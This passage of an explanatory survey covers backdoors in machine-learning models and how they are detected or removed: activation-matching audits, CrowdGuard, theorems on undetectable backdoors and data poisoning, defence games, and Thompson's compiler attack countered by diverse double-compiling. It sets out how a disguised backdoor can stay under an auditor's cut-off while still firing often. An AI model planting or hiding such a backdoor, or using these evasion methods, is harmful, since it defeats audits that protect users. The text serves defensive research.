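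The near-misses in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* are side effects of this kind. Hardly any ordinary prompts come close to matching an arbitrary string of characters, so an attacker who uses one as a trigger has fewer of these side effects to hide.

An attacker can try to suppress the side effects, but doing so might weaken the backdoor. Two groups of researchers have tested how much an attacker loses by hiding from their own detection methods.

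### Hiding from activation matching

Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knew that the auditor would fine-tune a reference to imitate the suspect, but did not know the auditor's prompts or random seed. They made six disguised versions of their Harry Potter model. The table gives the score of the group of prompts that mention Harry Potter without the obsession, and its rank among the 518 groups. (The scores appear to use Euclidean distance, which explains why the undisguised model scores 3.24 here and 6.06 with cosine distance.)

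| Version | Fires on triggers | Fires when it should not | Score of related prompts | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| Disguised A | 43% | 6% | 3.12 | 9 |
| Disguised B | 44% | 13% | 2.94 | 14 |
| Disguised C | 35% | 8% | 2.40 | 16 |
| Disguised D | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
| Disguised E | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Disguised F | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

Every disguise cut the backdoor's success rate by more than half, and four of the six versions still scored above the 1.645 cut-off. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor.

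That conclusion looks too strong given Version E, which scored just under the cut-off but still fired on 48% of triggers, more than any other disguised version. An auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have missed the Harry Potter prompts in five of the six disguised versions.

A success rate of 48% may be enough for an attacker who can try again. If attempts succeed independently, at least one of three different triggered prompts would work 86% of the time. But version E's backdoor also fired on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it. If that rate applies to ordinary questions about Harry Potter, an auditor who read the replies to ten such questions would have a 57% chance of seeing the backdoor's output.

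Haselhorst and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. They tested one backdoor and one general approach to disguising it, and an attacker with more time might find a better disguise.

### Hiding from CrowdGuard

CrowdGuard did better against disguised attacks. The attackers in its standard experiment tried to look honest by keeping their models' weights close to the shared model's. Rieger and colleagues also tried disguising the layer outputs that CrowdGuard measures, but the poisoned models became easier to identify. CrowdGuard made no mistakes at any of the nine levels of emphasis that attackers placed on concealment. It also caught every attacker when two groups of malicious clients tried to make their models less alike by poisoning different shares of their data (10% and 30%).

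The standard attack beat some other defences. Its success rate was 100% against Krum and 80% against a clustering method called Auror, the same as with no defence. The clients' very uneven data also contributed to these failures, so these results do not measure the effect of the disguise alone.

Rieger and colleagues think CrowdGuard is hard to fool mainly because attackers cannot adapt their models to other clients' private data. This can't be the whole explanation, because CrowdGuard also caught every attacker when all the clients had similar data, and an attacker's own photographs should then be a good substitute for the other clients'. Their other explanation is that an attacker who puts too much weight on concealment fails to plant a working backdoor, and averaging the clients' models removes what is left of it.

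All the poisoned models in these experiments had fully working backdoors, so the tests didn't cover a partly weakened one like version E. CrowdGuard also assumes that most clients are honest, so it offers no protection against a colluding majority.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Both groups tested attacks they had built themselves, and the failure of one attack doesn't rule out a better one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) instead proved, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

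The paper's example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key with which it can slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it. There are two main results:

| | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random features |
| What the auditor can examine | The answers of the backdoored model and of the clean original | The suspect's weights and its training data |
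| What is infeasible | Finding even one input on which the two models differ | Telling a backdoored network from an honestly trained one |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding a faint pattern in random data, are hard |

Under the first result, even an auditor who had the clean original could not find an input on which the two models disagree, so output searches like those of DeepXplore and DifFense would fail. The result does not cover comparisons of activations, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who reads the weights. An auditor who looked inside might notice it. But finding a trigger remains infeasible even with the backdoored model's weights, so the usual way of confirming a flag, which is to produce a trigger, would fail on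 a model that really had a backdoor.

The second result does cover activations, because anyone with a network's weights can compute its activations on any input. Suppose an auditor trained a pool of clean and poisoned networks, as the consumer authority in Berta and colleagues' scenario does, and used their activations to recognise this kind of backdoor. The whole procedure, including the training, would be an efficient test, and the theorem rules out any efficient test that does appreciably better than guessing. This limit holds for every layer and similarity measure, so replacing CKA with a measure more sensitive to faint signals would not help.

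However, the networks in the second result are much simpler than modern ones, with a first layer of random weights that training never adjusts. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that ordinary networks receive. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers, again under an unproven assumption about computational hardness.

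These theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but most actual backdoors may still be easy to find. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted by poisoning data are probably detectable, because existing methods find statistical traces of them.

The second theorem also covers only comparisons with honest networks in general, so it does not apply if the auditor knows which random numbers an honest trainer would have used. The auditor could then produce the exact network that honest training would have given, and any difference in the weights would be evidence of tampering.

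### Attackers who can only poison data

Many attackers can only add examples to a model's training data and can't choose its weights or random numbers. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if the rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels, these attackers can't install one that nobody else could work out. Such a rule would be like a digital signature, which people can check without being able to forge it.

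Suppose training on 1,000 labelled examples produces a model that recognises the attacker's triggers. That training procedure is then a way to learn the rule from 1,000 examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run it too. If the attacker's model wrongly classifies at most a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the defender's copy has an overall error rate of at most

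$$\max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

with the same probability that the attacker's training succeeds. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easily learned secret rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. With a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance.

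The theorem is more useful after an attack than before one. A company that collected enough triggered prompts from an incident could reconstruct the rule and block new triggers. An auditor examining a new model has no such prompts, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the auditor could detect that a backdoor exists.

### When defence is provably possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, avoid the impossibility results by asking a different question. Their defender has a model and one particular input, and must decide whether that input sets off a backdoor. This suits a monitor that checks inputs while a model is in use better than an auditor who has to approve the model beforehand. The game has four steps:

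1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a clean model and the distribution its inputs come from.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the clean model on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to tell which.

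The guarantee requires the trigger to be random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could start from either of two models that disagree on it, and there would be no way to tell which was the original. An auditor comparing two suppliers' models faces the same ambiguity. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to them.

The general defence resembles differential testing, except that the defender builds the comparison group from the suspect model itself. The defender draws many small samples of the suspect model's answers on random inputs, trains a new predictor on each sample, and runs the predictors on the doubtful input. If most of their predictions differ from the suspect model's answer, the defender rejects the input. The method works because a small sample will probably include none of the inputs the attacker changed.

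How well the defence works depends on the VC dimension of the class of models, which is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor affects one input in 10,000. With samples of 2,000 answers, each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an affected input. Given enough votes, the defender is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time. The defence is reliable when $\varepsilon$, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension.

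A large neural network has an enormous VC dimension, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers. The general method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that is efficiently learnable. But they prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all reasonably sized logical circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit to hide what it does. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence is guaranteed to work for networks in general, although the networks people train in practice may be easier to defend.

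Decision trees show how internal evidence can help. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches an endpoint. If inputs are uniformly random, about one in a million reaches any given endpoint that is 20 tests deep. In a clean tree with 1,000 endpoints, less than 0.1% of inputs can therefore require 20 or more tests.

Suppose a backdoor changes the output on fewer than one input in a trillion. The output must also change on every input that gives the same answers as the trigger in both the clean and the backdoored tree. The trigger's two paths therefore need at least 40 questions between them, so one has at least 20. The clean tree's path is almost certainly shorter than that, so the long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The defender can then detect the trigger by counting questions, without a second model. Nobody has found an equally simple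 internal sign that must accompany a backdoor in a deep network.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Another option is to make any backdoor harmless without checking whether the model has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach builds on older methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45, a user picks a random number, say 20, and runs the program on 37 + 20 and 45 − 20. If it returns 57 and 25, the user runs it on 57 + 25 and gets 82. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating the process with different random numbers and taking the majority almost always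 gives the right sum. A saboteur who corrupted only the program's answer to 37 + 45 would have almost no effect on the result, because the method hardly ever runs the program on that sum directly.

The 2024 paper proves that similar methods work on learned models when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical functions. This assumption is about the task, not the model, so an attacker who controls the model cannot violate it. The defender needs only answers from the model, though some methods also use correctly labelled examples.

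A common alternative is to average a model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input, but an attacker can defeat this by corrupting the answers for every input near the original. The new methods run the model on inputs that each look random on their own, and the attacker must leave most of those answers intact to keep the model accurate.

A customer could apply such a method to every supplier's model without accusing anyone. But most tasks, such as recognising street signs, have no known structure of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

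### Thompson's malicious compiler

Comparison has defeated a deliberate attack in at least one case, and it involved compilers. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to hide malicious code in the C compiler used with the Unix operating system. The compiler was itself written in C, so producing a new version meant compiling its source code with the old one. The attack has four steps:

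1. Add code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program and compiles it so that it also accepts a password Thompson knows.
2. Add more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions when compiling it.
3. Compile the altered source and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both additions from the source.

The source code is now clean, but the installed compiler puts the additions back whenever it compiles that source. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted software. According to *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it.

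In neural network terms, the malicious compiler has two triggers: the login program and the compiler's source. Random test programs resemble neither, so the compiler would pass McKeeman's test. Wheeler considers it "extremely unlikely" that random comparison would find such an attack.

### Diverse double-compiling

The defence that Wheeler describes nevertheless grew out of McKeeman's work, which inspired Henry Spencer to propose it in 1998. It needs the suspect compiler $A$, the source code $s$ that supposedly produced it, and a second compiler $T$ from somebody else. If $c(s, X)$ is the program that results from compiling $s$ with compiler $X$, the procedure is as follows:

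1. Compile $s$ with $A$ and check that the result is identical to $A$. This confirms that compilation is repeatable, but a malicious compiler would pass too.
2. Compile $s$ with $T$ to get $c(s,T)$.
3. Use $c(s,T)$ to compile $s$ again.
4. Compare the result with $A$, bit for bit.

The program from the second step will contain different machine code from $A$, because $T$ translates C in its own way. But if $s$ really is the source of $A$, the two programs behave alike. Given the same source code to compile, they must produce the same output:

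$$c(s,\,c(s,T)) = c(s,A) = A$$

If $A$ contains Thompson's additions, the result will lack them, so the files will differ. $A$ cannot affect the result, because nobody runs it in the second or third step.

Like two separately trained clean networks, $A$ and $c(s,T)$ do the same job with different internals, which makes them extremely difficult to compare directly. The second compilation removes all the harmless variation, so the auditor needs no threshold and even a single differing bit is worth investigating.

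The procedure doesn't require a majority of clean compilers either. Even $T$ may contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this compilation in the same way as the code in $A$. To pass the comparison, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way.

Wheeler first demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C compiler. His dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, added a formal proof and demonstrations on GCC, a small Lisp compiler and a deliberately corrupted version of it.

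The method depends on three things:

- Source code. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to check the source for malicious code.
- An independent second compiler. Ideally, it comes from different developers, and nobody has ever compiled it with $A$. An older compiler is better because its developers could hardly have planted code aimed at a compiler that did not yet exist.
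- Reproducible output. Even a time stamp in the file would spoil an exact match. If differences remain, the auditor has to show that they are harmless, which Wheeler considers extremely difficult when an attacker may have put them there.

### What training would have to supply

The equivalent of source code for a neural network is everything that determines its final weights: the training data and its order, the program, the settings, the starting weights and any other random numbers. An auditor with all of this could repeat the training on an independent system and compare the weights bit for bit. Exact reproduction would reduce the baseline variation to zero, so even the backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem would be visible.

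Exact reproduction is difficult because computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and training can amplify the differences. Berta and colleagues' authority therefore does not expect an identical copy. For an identical copy, the supplier and auditor would have to use the same order and rounding for every operation. This is harder on different hardware, but using the same hardware would make the check less independent.

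Repeating the training also takes about as much computation as the original run, and the supplier has to reveal the data. Cryptographic methods could let a supplier prove that it carried out the training correctly, so the customer would not have to repeat it. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues expected producing such a proof to take considerably more work than the training. They also noted that this approach suits a customer who specifies the training and only rents the computers. A customer who relies on the supplier's expertise has no agreed procedure to check.

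The proof must also cover the random numbers, because the attacker in the second theorem follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the supplier prove it drew them properly, or that several servers generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest.

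Rieger and colleagues say that clients in federated learning could also train on the protected hardware that CrowdGuard uses for its comparison. The server could then verify which training program a client had run, but not whether the client's images were correctly labeled.

Verified training would therefore leave poisoned data as the main way to plant a backdoor. If the backdoor entered only through labels, Kaneko's theorem would apply, and a defender with enough examples of the trigger could reconstruct the rule. The theorem would not cover training inputs that an attacker designed around a secret key.

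Checking the data is also much harder than checking a compiler's source code. A programmer reading the source code has a reasonable chance of noticing code that looks for the login program. The poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments were a tiny fraction of the training text. An exact match between the retrained model and the supplier's would not reveal them, because both models would have the backdoor.
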